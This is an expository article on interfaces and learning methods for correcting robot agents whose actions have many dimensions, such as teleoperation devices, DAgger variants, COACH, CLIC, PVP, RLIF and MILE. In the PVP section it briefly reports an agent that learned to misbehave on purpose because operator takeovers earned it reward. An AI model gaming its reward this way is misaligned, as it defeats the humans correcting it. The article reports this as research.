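# Human interfaces for correcting agents with high-dimensional actions

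## Why many-dimensional actions are hard to correct

An interface for correcting an autonomous agent is anything that lets a person see what the agent is doing and change it, such as a joystick, a sensor glove, a typed sentence or a stop button. The agent, which may be a robot arm, a car or a program that edits code, repeatedly sets many quantities at once. The operator, the person who watches the agent and gives it feedback or takes control, can usually set only a few at a time. Most research on this problem comes from robotics, and much of it from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot through an input device, usually at a distance.

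### Actions and degrees of freedom

A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair can have seven joints, while its user controls it with a joystick that tilts along two axes. *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (Losey, Jeon et al., 2021) studies this pairing as a way for people with physical disabilities to eat without a caregiver's help. At every step the arm needs seven numbers, such as a turning speed for each joint, which together make up one action. The action space is the set of all actions the arm could take at that step, and its dimension is how many numbers specify one action, here seven. Each independent way a device can move is a degree of freedom (DoF), so roboticists call the arm 7-DoF and the joystick 2-DoF.

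Two common ways to describe what the arm is doing are joint space, which lists its joint angles, and task space, which gives the position and orientation of its hand or tool. Task space takes six numbers, three for the fork's position and three for its orientation. People mostly think in task space ("lower the fork"), and the joystick mappings that Losey and colleagues describe also use it. In one control mode the stick moves the fork in the horizontal plane, in another it moves the fork up and down and turns it about the vertical axis, and in a third it tilts the fork. They say that cutting and stabbing one piece of tofu takes five mode settings in a row, if the user makes no mistakes.

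When the arm acts by itself, its actions come from a policy, a learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) defines as a system that takes camera images and a written instruction and directly generates control commands. The definition excludes models that pick a skill from a prepared list. An operator could correct a list-picking robot by choosing another skill, but a VLA model outputs a stream of numbers and has no list to choose from.

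Policy and operator can also drive the arm together. In shared control, the executed action combines the operator's input with the agent's own command, and Losey and colleagues use the simplest formula for it:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_r$$

Here $a_h$ is the action the person commands, $a_r$ is the robot's own action, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (pure teleoperation) to 1 (full autonomy). $a_h$ must have seven numbers to be blended with $a_r$, so something must first convert the joystick's two numbers into seven.

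### Two numbers against fifty-four

The gap between the numbers a robot needs and those a joystick supplies widens with more capable hardware. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a robot with two 7-DoF arms and two five-fingered hands of 20 DoF each, so one action takes 54 numbers. The robot runs at 30 steps a second, so the policy puts out 1,620 numbers every second. Reading the joystick faster does not help, because the robot needs all 54 numbers at each reading and the joystick supplies only two, a ratio of 27 to 1.

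*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) reports that the most comprehensive models of the human hand have 20 to 25 degrees of freedom. About two thirds of the commercial human-like hands in its survey have nearly as many motors as joints. The number of motors determines how many numbers a policy must set. One hand in the survey has 19 degrees of freedom but only two motors, and the rest of its motion follows passively, so a policy for that hand would need to set only two numbers.

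Suppose a fixed linear mapping turns the joystick input $u$ into an action $a = Bu$, where $B$ is a matrix with 54 rows and 2 columns. The operator can then reach only the actions on a two-dimensional plane in the 54-dimensional action space. If the right correction is to loosen the left thumb slightly while the right wrist holds still, and that action lies off the plane, the operator cannot produce it. A curved mapping replaces the plane with a curved surface, and a mode switch replaces it with another plane, but at any instant the operator still has only a two-dimensional set of actions to choose from. Switching between planes works when the robot can wait, as with a fork held above a plate, but it works badly when a pen is slipping between two fingers.

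A better device, such as a glove that reports every finger joint, would solve only part of this problem, because there is a limit to how much a person can deliberately specify per second with any device. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed measurements from most of a century and concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist produces two five-character words a second, and each character carries roughly one bit of information because English is so predictable. Optimal performance in laboratory motor tasks is 10 to 12 bits a second. Common devices deliver less. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second for a mouse, depending on the layout and difficulty of the task, and under half a bit a second for the brain-computer interface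 it tested, which may be the only kind of interface available to people who cannot use their hands.

The robot's 1,080 numbers carry less information than their count suggests, because fingers move together and smoothly. Most of the 54 numbers can be predicted from the others and from the previous step. It is therefore too crude to assume that each of the 1,080 carries one bit, which would make the policy a hundred times faster than the typist. Welte and Rayyes cite work in which five dimensions were enough to represent the relevant grasps of a whole hand. Researchers who study these interfaces often try to exploit this redundancy, so that the operator supplies only what the software could not have guessed.

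The 10-bit figure is disputed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they say accounts for most of a person's information throughput. If they are right, an interface that lets the operator simply move a hand could carry much more information than one that asks for a series of choices, though a joystick has too few channels either way.

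### The oversight loop

The mismatch in dimension affects some parts of the correction cycle more than others. Suppose the arm is feeding its user and the policy brings the fork down at the wrong angle.

1. The agent acts. At 20 steps a second it has taken 20 actions by the time one second has gone by.
2. The operator notices the problem. Nobody reads joint angles off a screen at that speed, so the operator watches the fork and infers from its motion that something is wrong.
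3. The operator decides what to do: stop the arm, nudge it, take over, or wait and see whether the policy recovers.
4. The operator expresses the correction through the interface. This is where two numbers have to become seven, or 54.
5. The operator hands control back, ideally from a position in which the policy knows what to do.
6. Engineers add the episode to the training data and retrain the policy, so that next time the fork comes down properly.

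An intervention is any moment when the operator overrides, stops or adjusts what the agent is doing. Not every system learns from interventions. A factory robot's stop button, for example, only protects people. In interactive imitation learning, people correct an agent while it acts and the agent learns from those corrections. Welte and Rayyes consider this promising for many-fingered robot hands, partly because a policy needs more training data as the action space grows. In August 2025, however, they found that its use on such hands remained limited.

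The cycle also takes effort from the operator, even in a session with no interventions. Researchers usually measure this effort with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six factors on a scale from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well or badly the task went. For each of the 15 possible pairs of factors, the operator then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5. According to NASA's manual, the overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

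A joystick user might rate mental demand at 80 (weight 5), effort at 70 (weight 4), time pressure at 60 (weight 3), performance at 40 (weight 2), frustration at 50 (weight 1) and physical demand at 10 (weight 0). The score is then 990 / 15 = 66. A high performance rating means a poor result, which has confused some people, according to the manual. The index records how a task felt but doesn't measure whether the operator missed an error, and an operator who has stopped paying attention may well report a light workload.

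### Why errors compound, and what DAgger does about it

The simplest way to train a policy from human examples is behaviour cloning, which fits the policy to reproduce an expert's action in each situation recorded during demonstrations. But the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters next. If a small error puts a robot's fork a centimetre to the left, where the expert never put it, the policy has no example to follow there and makes a larger error.

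*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard worst-case analysis of this problem. A policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps, compared with a naive expectation of $T\epsilon$. For example, a 30-second task at 20 steps a second has 600 steps. With an error probability of one in ten thousand per step, the naive expectation is 0.06 mistakes and the worst case is 36.

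Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). It trains a first policy on demonstrations, runs it, and records the situations it reaches. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled examples to the old data, retrains the policy, and repeats the process, so the policy learns what to do in the situations its own mistakes lead to. The best policy in the series is guaranteed an excess cost of at most about $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations visited during training, and $u$ bounds how much one wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the excess cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If the mistake can't be repaired, as when the glass is already on the floor,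 $u$ can grow with $T$ and the advantage disappears.

Both results treat an action as either right or wrong, which suits discrete choices such as the words a language model writes. A robot's joint commands are continuous and never exactly right. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, on some tasks, any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. More complex policies can avoid the problem, including diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from random ones, and action chunking, in which the policy commits to several steps at a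 time. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations can also avoid it. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only by watching the expert can guarantee against exponential error.

These are worst cases, and errors may compound less severely in practice. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports experiments on policies trained with 100 to 1,000 scripted demonstrations. Compounding errors played a significant role only at 100, and adding data beyond 200 made a modest difference. This weakens the case that compounding errors explain every failure, but corrections are still needed. On the 54-number robot, Zhu and colleagues started with 200 demonstrations per task and still had systematic failures to fix on all five tasks, whatever the cause.

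DAgger has a practical defect when the expert is a person. During data collection, the original algorithm may choose at random at each step, with weighted odds, whether to carry out the expert's action or the policy's. Another variant always carries out the policy's action and only records the expert's choices. Either way, a half-trained policy controls the machine at least some of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people steer by feeling how the machine responds. Random switching feels something like a lag in the controls, so they begin to overcorrect. When the policy always acts, they get no response to their input at all.

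In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated version of DAgger, the policy acts until the operator judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The operator then takes over completely, steers back to safety, and returns control when ready. Only these recovery stretches become new training data. They tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. In the final tests, the behaviour cloning policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that the tests covered too few kilometres to prove much. In simulation, where they could test more, the human-gated policy also learned faster and more steadily.

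They also trained several copies of the policy's network, measured how much the copies disagreed at each moment the driver took over, and derived a threshold from those values. In simulation, the finished policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started below it.

This loop has become the standard form for robots, but the car was easier to correct than many robots are. Its policy put out only two numbers, steering angle and speed, and a wheel and pedals supply exactly those two, so the operator could give the whole correct action by driving. The 54-number robot has no controls that match its actions so directly. Kelly and colleagues also restrict their method to settings where the person can quickly recognise danger and react to it, which is harder to assume as more joints move at once.

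### Two purposes of an interface

People correct agents to prevent harm now and to produce data that will help the agent do better later. A single intervention can serve both purposes, but the best design for one may be poor for the other. A stop button is fast and nearly impossible to misuse, but it yields almost no data beyond the fact that something was wrong. In the variant of DAgger where the expert labels actions without ever controlling the machine, the expert provides examples from the situations the policy actually gets into but cannot prevent an accident.

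Human-gated control sits between these, but it still involves a tradeoff between safety and instructive data. Intervening early is safer, but the policy then sees few examples of recovery from serious trouble. The operator can get more instructive data by waiting, at greater risk. Kelly and colleagues expect experts to steer the data away from the riskier regions whenever they can.

Even within a single takeover, the two purposes can require different numbers. When an operator takes over one hand of the 54-number robot, Zhu and colleagues move the hand gradually, over two seconds, from the policy's last command to the operator's, because a sudden jump could disturb the task. In the training data they record the operator's own command throughout, even during those two seconds when the robot is carrying out a different action, because the operator's command is what the policy should learn.

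## What a correction can tell the agent

An operator who takes over a robot completely gives its policy a full action to copy, but most interfaces allow less. Someone using a feeding arm may only be able to stop it, mark a bite as bad or nudge the fork lower. The agent then has to work out the rest of the action from other sources, such as its earlier training or trial and error.

### From a stop to a full action

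| What the operator gives | Example with a feeding arm | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or veto | Halts the arm as the fork comes down | What was wrong, and what to do instead |
| Good or bad | Rates the bite "bad" | What would have been better |
| Preference | Picks one of two approaches to the plate | Whether either was any good |
| Direction of change | Signals "lower" | How much lower |
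| Some dimensions only | Sets the fork's tilt and nothing else | Whether the other numbers were right |
| Full replacement action | Steers the whole arm | Nothing, if the person steers well |

The table is ordered roughly from least to most informative. The order is only approximate because a rough direction for all 54 numbers in a two-handed robot's action can convey more than exact values for two of them. An absolute correction specifies the action the agent should have taken, while a relative correction specifies only the direction in which the action should change.

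Welte and Rayyes group ratings and preferences as evaluative feedback and the more specific signals as corrective feedback. People can give evaluative feedback without being able to do the task, as long as they can judge it, but the agent then has to find the right action by exploring. Learning from preferences often takes many trials, some of them unsafe, so they consider it mainly suited to simulation. In one of their examples, a many-fingered hand learned its task in simulation, and people then chose the more human-like of two motions. It would be very hard to specify human-like motion joint by joint.

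Even people who know a task well can find it hard to give full actions. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) cites a user study of an assembly task in which how well people assembled the parts by hand barely correlated with how well they did it by guiding a robot arm.

### Counting the answers

Suppose the agent has no idea which action is right, and the operator must narrow each of its $n$ numbers to a tenth of its range. That divides the action space into $10^n$ boxes, one of which is correct. A yes/no answer can at best halve the number of remaining boxes, so the operator needs at least

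$$\log_2(10^n) = n\log_2 10 \approx 3.32\,n$$

answers. This comes to 24 for a seven-joint arm, 107 for a pair of hands with 16 degrees of freedom each, and 180 for the 54-number robot, all for a single state. At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimated for human behaviour, 180 answers take 18 seconds, and the robot takes 540 actions in that time.

Real answers are usually much less useful than this. An answer halves the possibilities only if the question was well chosen, and a veto responds to whatever the agent tried. If the agent tries one of $10^{54}$ boxes and the operator stops it, $10^{54}-1$ boxes remain. Directions narrow the possibilities far faster. If the agent tries the middle of every range and the operator gives a correct plus or minus for each of the 54 numbers, all 54 ranges shrink by half at once. Four rounds narrow each number to a sixteenth of its range, but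 the operator has to get 216 signs right.

The bound assumes that the numbers are independent, but in real movements they are not. A 20-DoF hand would otherwise need 67 answers, but 17 can be enough with the five grasp dimensions that Welte and Rayyes cite. A trained policy also starts close to the right action most of the time, so the operator only has to correct the remaining error. Answers given at different moments also add up, because a neural network that learns to lower the fork over one plate will probably lower it over a similar plate too.

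Schmittle and colleagues show that even vague feedback can be enough in the long run. They convert each piece of feedback into a loss, which gives every available action a score that is lower for actions the feedback favours. The lowest-scoring action only has to close some fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between what the agent did and what the teacher wanted. Under their assumptions, total regret over $T$ rounds then grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}/\alpha$, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. If the feedback is half as informative, so that $\alpha$ is halved, the bound doubles.

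Schmittle and colleagues tested this on a simulated model car that chose among 64 short paths. Programmed teachers named the right path, picked the better of two, or gave hints such as "avoid doors". In one house, all three kinds of feedback brought the cost close to zero within 5,000 steps. In the other two houses, they levelled off at a higher cost, which the researchers attributed to the threshold at which the teacher stepped in. With 64 options, six answers that each rule out half of those remaining are enough to identify the right one, and the software can score every option, which it cannot do for the action space of a robot hand.

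### COACH and the problem of old advice

COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), which Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar developed, needs only directions. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, set out how it works:

1. The agent observes the state and carries out the action $a$ that its policy proposes.
2. For each dimension of the action, the operator signals $h = +1$ (more), $-1$ (less) or $0$ (no comment).
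3. The algorithm multiplies $h$ by a fixed magnitude $e$, which the designer chose in advance.
4. It adjusts the policy so that the policy's output in that state moves towards $a + h \cdot e$.

Because $e$ is fixed, the operator cannot request a large change with a single correction. The original COACH compensates with a second model, trained to predict the operator's feedback. When the operator repeatedly corrects in the same direction, the predictions become stronger and the updates grow, but when the operator alternates between more and less, the predictions cancel out and the updates shrink.

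Deep COACH (D-COACH) uses a neural network as the policy and replaces the prediction model with a memory of past corrections, on which it keeps retraining the network. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) tested the memory with a simulated teacher on balancing a pole and driving a racing car. With the memory, the agent learned more from advice that was wrong 20% of the time than it learned from perfect advice without the memory.

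The racing car's action had three numbers: steering, acceleration and brake. Human teachers did better when one key changed several of them. "Forward" raised the acceleration and released the brake, and "left" steered left and eased off the acceleration. After about 75 minutes of corrections from an experienced teacher, the car averaged 903 points, just over the 900 needed for the task to count as solved. Combined keys reduce the number of signals the operator must give, but only if the designer knows beforehand which numbers should change together.

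However, corrections in the memory can become outdated as the policy improves. Suppose the right grip strength is 0.6, the policy uses 0.2, and the operator signals "more" with $e = 0.1$. D-COACH stores 0.3 as the target for that state. After more corrections the policy reaches 0.6, but retraining on the stored example pulls it back toward 0.3. The operator's advice that 0.2 was too weak is still true, but the target computed from it is now wrong. D-COACH limits this effect by discarding old corrections, which also loses information that the operator worked to provide. In the 2018 experiments, it kept the latest 200 corrections for the pole and 1,000 for the car.

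### Sets of acceptable actions

CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections) stores what the operator's advice actually implies. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, convert each correction into a set of actions that are consistent with it, and train the policy to choose from that set. They use three shapes:

- **Half-space.** This contains every action closer to the corrected action $a^h$ than to the robot's action $a^r$. In the grip example it contains everything above 0.25, so it still includes 0.6 after the policy has improved. It divides the action space in two, much like one yes/no answer.
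- **Polytope.** The algorithm intersects several half-spaces to get something close to a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. The designer sets its opening angle according to how far the operator's direction can be trusted.
- **Ball.** This contains the actions within a certain distance of $a^h$, always less than or equal to the distance from $a^h$ to $a^r$. It suits absolute corrections, where the operator's action should already be nearly right. If the ball shrinks to a point, the method becomes ordinary copying.

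As corrections accumulate, the overlap between their sets shrinks. If the operator later signals "less" at a grip of 0.7, the second half-space contains everything below 0.65, and the overlap runs from 0.25 to 0.65. Li and colleagues prove that for a fixed state with a single connected region of good actions, the overlap eventually contains only good actions. Their proof assumes that the policy keeps trying actions throughout the remaining region, the operator has some chance of correcting each bad one, and every set includes at least one good action.

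In practice, an operator almost never corrects exactly the same state twice, so the method relies on the network to generalise. CLIC does not store the overlap itself. For each correction with set $\hat{A}$ in state $s$, it reduces the loss

$$\ell = -\log \pi_\theta(a \in \hat{A} \mid s)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The loss is low when the policy puts most of its probability inside the set, wherever in the set that is. To compute it, the algorithm samples actions from the current policy, scores how well each fits the set, and shifts probability towards those that fit. Actions that the policy already favours count for more. When Li and colleagues instead gave all sampled actions equal weight, performance fell sharply, because each set also contains bad actions and equal weights pull the policy towards those too.

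The comparison covered four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, fitting a square nut, picking up a can, and lifting an object with two arms. At every second step, a scripted teacher corrected the agent if the agent's action was far enough from the teacher's. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks.

| Method | Exact action | Random error added | Direction off by 45° | Direction only |
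|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC with polytopes | 95% | 91% | 88% | 93% |
| CLIC with balls | 97% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Diffusion policy | 96% | 34% | 30% | 2% |
| HG-DAgger | 78% | 17% | 28% | – |
| D-COACH | – | – | – | 39% |

With exact corrections, CLIC has almost no advantage over a diffusion policy that copies each action. Its advantage is larger when the teacher is imprecise, because copying reproduces the teacher's errors. The ball fails completely when the teacher gives only directions. In the grip example, a ball around 0.3 reaches 0.4 at most, so it excludes the correct value.

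In a partial-feedback test on the two-arm task, the teacher corrected only one arm at a time. CLIC succeeded 99% of the time with polytopes and 92% with balls. The diffusion policy, which also copied whatever the uncorrected arm was doing, succeeded 90% of the time. A diffusion method designed for corrupted data matched CLIC's 99%, so sets are not the only way to handle partial feedback.

The opening angle of the cone matters more as the number of dimensions grows. When the teacher's direction was off by 45°, success on the nut task dropped at angles below 90° because the cone could miss the right action. When the direction was exact, success dropped above 120° because the cone included too many bad actions. If all 54 numbers in a two-handed robot's action are wrong by the same amount and the operator can fix only two, the correction points 79° away from the right direction. The cone would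 need an opening of 158° to include the right direction, which makes it nearly a half-space and not much more informative than a single yes or no.

Li and colleagues also trained a real seven-joint arm, with a person giving corrections through a mouse that moves in six dimensions. In the hardest version of one task, the arm had to change contact at least five times to push one object into another. Each method was tested from ten starting positions. CLIC succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 30% for a diffusion policy trained on the same data.

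In another task, the arm had to catch a swinging ball. The task was too fast for the person to demonstrate, so they corrected the arm and the gripper separately, using only directions. By the end, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and on the first attempt 40% of the time. For pouring, the person steered the bottle fully during the first 16 episodes and then switched to small directional corrections. Success rose from 60% in episode 26 to 90% by episode 41. Starting with full control and then switching to small corrections seems sensible for other tasks too, since a policy needs smaller changes as it improves. But the robot hand in these tests was controlled by a single number, so the tests don't show how CLIC would perform on a hand with many fingers.

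### Learning from pairs

A takeover also produces a comparison: the operator's action was better than the one it replaced. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, train a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate how good action $a$ is in state $s$. Their method (PVP) gives the operator's action $a_h$ a target value of +1 and the agent's overridden action $a_n$ a target of −1, by minimising

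$$|Q(s,a_h) - 1|^2 + |Q(s,a_n) + 1|^2$$

PVP then uses temporal-difference learning to spread these values to steps where nobody intervened. It sets the value of each step to slightly less than the best value available at the next one, so actions gain value if they lead towards approved situations and lose value if they lead towards overridden ones. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest value.

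A simpler scheme would give the agent a reward of +1 whenever the operator is in control. Peng and colleagues tried something like this, and the agent learned nothing useful. It kept misbehaving because that made the operator take over, which earned it more reward.

In one driving simulator, with a person correcting by keyboard, an agent trained with PVP reached its destination in 86% of tests after 14,600 steps of human control. The figure for HG-DAgger was under 5% after 39,000 steps. PVP's success rate fell to 22% without temporal-difference learning. PVP also trained an agent to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* in 16 minutes. Because people's time was limited, Peng and colleagues ran the competing human-in-the-loop methods only a few times, so the exact margins are uncertain.

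In Li and colleagues' tests, by contrast, PVP never succeeded on three of the four manipulation tasks, even with exact corrections, and reached 44% success on the fourth. They argue that a pair establishes only which of two actions is better and doesn't constrain the values of other actions. A car has only steering, throttle and brake, so a few thousand pairs can cover most of what it might do. A larger action space contains far more untested actions that the network might happen to rate highly.

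The type of policy matters as well as the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues used PVP to train a policy that can spread its probability over many separate regions. They point out that when a simpler policy has one central action and a fixed spread around it, a pairwise loss moves the centre directly towards the better action. Pairs may therefore work better on robot arms than these results suggest, if the task has only one good solution. PVP also requires an operator who can demonstrate the task, but people can state preferences without that ability. For example, they can say which way of walking they prefer for a six-legged robot even when nobody could set the force at each of its joints.

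### Correcting the result instead of the action

So far the operator has corrected the numbers the agent outputs, but people often find it easier to say what should happen. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues did this in a small way with a two-wheeled robot whose actions were its wheel speeds. The teacher corrected the robot's forward and turning speeds instead, and software calculated the wheel speeds. This was possible because the designers knew how the wheel speeds determined the robot's motion.

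Jauhri, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in State-Space*, present TIPS, a method in which the agent learns that relationship. The operator signals an increase or decrease in some feature of the state, such as the gripper's horizontal position. As in COACH, the algorithm multiplies the signal by a fixed magnitude, here adding the result to the current state to get the desired state, $s + h \cdot e$. It then samples possible actions, uses a learned model to predict where each would lead, and chooses the one that comes closest to the desired state. The agent carries out this action immediately and learns from it. In one test on a real arm, the operator moved a laser dot around a whiteboard without thinking about the two joints that aimed it.

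People with no experience of the tasks trained agents by keyboard with both TIPS and D-COACH, in 22 sets of trials across three simulated tasks, then filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire. On a scale from 0 to 1, average mental demand was 0.29 with TIPS and 0.49 with D-COACH for balancing a pole, and 0.53 and 0.63 for reaching with a two-joint arm. Frustration was about 35% lower with TIPS on the first task and 25% lower on the second, and the agents learned faster.

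The third task, landing a spacecraft, showed no such benefit. Mental demand was 0.80 with both methods, and frustration was higher with TIPS (0.73 against 0.60). The craft crashed less often, but people struggled to land it, and it tended to drift off the screen. Errors in the learned model also caused jerky movements on the reaching and landing tasks, which the operators had to handle. Six to eight people did each task, so small differences mean little.

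All of these tasks had two-dimensional actions, and TIPS searched for a good action by sampling up to 1,000 at random. This is impractical for robots with many joints, because covering seven dimensions as densely as 500 samples cover two would take about 2.8 billion samples. Such robots would need a more efficient way to find the action that produces the desired result. The operator could still give the same corrections, since "move the gripper left" is one signal however many joints the arm has.

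### When people step in, and when they don't

An intervention also shows that something was going wrong, even if the correction is clumsy. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid such situations.

Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the agent learns to avoid behavior that makes the operator step in. It can use the operator's actions as examples of what is possible, but doesn't have to imitate them.

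Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that had to rotate a pen. The simulated expert intervened when a separate estimate rated the expert's action as clearly better than the agent's. With an expert that scored only about 10 out of 100 on the task, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger 29. With an expert that scored 90, the gap was smaller, with RLIF at 88 and HG-DAgger at 73. When the weak expert intervened at random moments instead, RLIF scored 28, so most of the benefit came from the timing.

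On a real seven-joint arm with a human operator, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 1.5 mm tolerance, succeeding in every trial. Each intervention conveys little information, as the counting argument shows, so the agent learns the rest by exploring, and it can start from some earlier data. This reduces the operator's work but requires more attempts by the robot. The method also depends on people judging well even when they can't perform the task well, and its results got worse as Luo and colleagues made the simulated expert's judgement less accurate.

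Most of the time the operator does nothing, and HG-DAgger and CLIC learn nothing from those stretches. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat them as evidence too. They assume that people step in when their own action would be sufficiently better than what they expect the robot to do:

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a')] - c\big)$$

Here $Q$ is again the value of an action, $a_h$ is what the person would do, and $a'$ is what they expect the robot to do. $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability, and $c$ is the cost of intervening. The algorithm learns the policy and a model of the person's expectations together by finding the pair that best explains when the person intervened and what they did.

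The cost $c$ determines how much the agent can learn from an operator who does nothing. When $c = 0$, the formula gives a 50% chance that the operator does not intervene if their action would be no better than the agent's. If their action would be better by 2, the chance is only 2%, so inaction is strong evidence that the agent is doing well. When $c = 3$, these chances rise to 99.9% and 84%, and the agent learns almost nothing from inaction. An awkward interface raises $c$, so it reduces what the agent learns even when the operator isn't using it.

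In simulation, MILE matched or beat five other methods, including HG-DAgger and RLIF, on four tasks with few interventions. The simulated people decided when to intervene by the same formula that MILE assumes. This gave MILE an advantage, so the tests with real people are better evidence. Using MILE, a six-joint arm learned to fit an octagonal block through a hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the comparison methods barely improved. In a study with ten participants, the formula was better than a plain neural network at predicting when they would intervene.

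Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ by hand for each task. They also assume that people accurately predict what the robot will do, and they leave out people's habit of waiting to see whether it recovers. The formula also doesn't account for an operator who failed to intervene because they were looking elsewhere.

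## Controlling the robot directly: devices and control spaces

A full replacement action is the most informative correction, but the operator has to set all of its numbers at once. Engineers first faced this problem in the 1940s, when nuclear laboratories needed people to handle radioactive material from behind a shielding wall.

### From switches to a second arm

*Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment* (Goertz, 1961) describes Argonne National Laboratory's electric manipulator of the late 1940s. It had a separate switch for each of the seven motions a general-purpose manipulator needs: three to move an object, three to turn it and one to grip it. The designers lined up most of the switches with the motions they drove, but this did not work for twist, because the control worked in reverse once the operator had swung the tongs round to face the other way. Operators worked slowly,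 by trial and error.

Argonne then gave the operator a second arm with the same seven motions and coupled it to the working arm, so that one copied the other. Goertz called the pair master and slave, and roboticists now often call them leader and follower. The coupling worked in both directions, so a push on the follower also moved the leader. Goertz thought this was very important, because handling objects involves a series of collisions, and an arm that doesn't yield hits hard. For most laboratory jobs that both machines could do, the coupled arms were about ten times as fast as the switches. Another laboratory had still measured them as 6 to 10 times slower than bare hands, and Goertz thought even this was optimistic, because the tests covered only jobs the machine could manage.

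Argonne also tried misaligning the follower arms with the leaders. Differences in height or sideways position caused no trouble, but when the directions of motion differed by about 30°, the work took considerably longer, and operators made a wrong movement first and then corrected it. Goertz did not report how many people or trials were involved, so these are an experienced engineer's estimates, not experimental results.

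### What the devices sense

| Device | What it senses | What it usually commands |
|---|---|---|
| Gamepad | Tilt of two thumbsticks, and buttons | Speed of a few joints, or of the robot's hand in a few directions |
| 3D mouse | Pushes and twists on a cap, in six dimensions | Velocity and turning speed of the robot's hand |
| Tracked VR controller | Position and orientation of the operator's hand | A matching movement of the robot's hand |
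| Leader arm | Its own joint angles | The robot's joint angles |
| Motion-capture glove or camera | Positions or joint angles of the operator's fingers | The robot's finger joints, after conversion |
| Guiding the robot by hand | The robot's own joint angles | Nothing, because the person moves the arm itself |

The cap of a 3D mouse hardly moves. Zhai's *User Performance in Relation to 3D Input Device Design* describes one model whose cap shifts by 5 mm and turns by 4°. An operator can use a VR controller without virtual reality, watching the real robot while the headset only tracks the controller.

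Each joint of a leader arm drives the corresponding joint of the robot, and operators learn the robot's limits by feeling them in the leader. But *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second arm nearly doubles the hardware.

Fingers are harder, because a robot hand differs from a human one in its proportions, joint axes and range of motion. Software therefore has to retarget the motion, converting it into commands that suit the robot's hand. In Kim and colleagues' system, a webcam locates 21 points on the operator's hand 30 times a second. The software then searches for the joint angles, within the robot's limits, that best reproduce certain vectors between those points. Cameras can't track fingers hidden behind others, and they add delay and jitter. Worn devices that measure the joints directly can track hidden fingers, but many need fitting or calibration for each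 operator. With either method, the robot's fingers can jump when the operator takes over if the operator's hand is in a different pose.

### Rate control and pose control

Wang, Praveena and Gleicher (2024), in *A Design Space of Control Coordinate Systems in Telemanipulation*, distinguish two ways of turning a hand movement into a robot movement. In rate control, the distance $d$ between the handle and its rest position sets the robot's velocity $v$. In pose control, which they call position control, a movement $\Delta p$ of the operator's hand produces a movement $\Delta x$ of the robot:

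$$v = k\,d \qquad\qquad \Delta x = \alpha\,\Delta p$$

Suppose an operator wants to move a fork 30 cm. With rate control and a top speed of 10 cm a second, they hold the stick all the way over for three seconds and let go. With pose control at $\alpha = 1$, they move their hand 30 cm. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 halves the effect of a tremor, but the hand then has to travel 60 cm.

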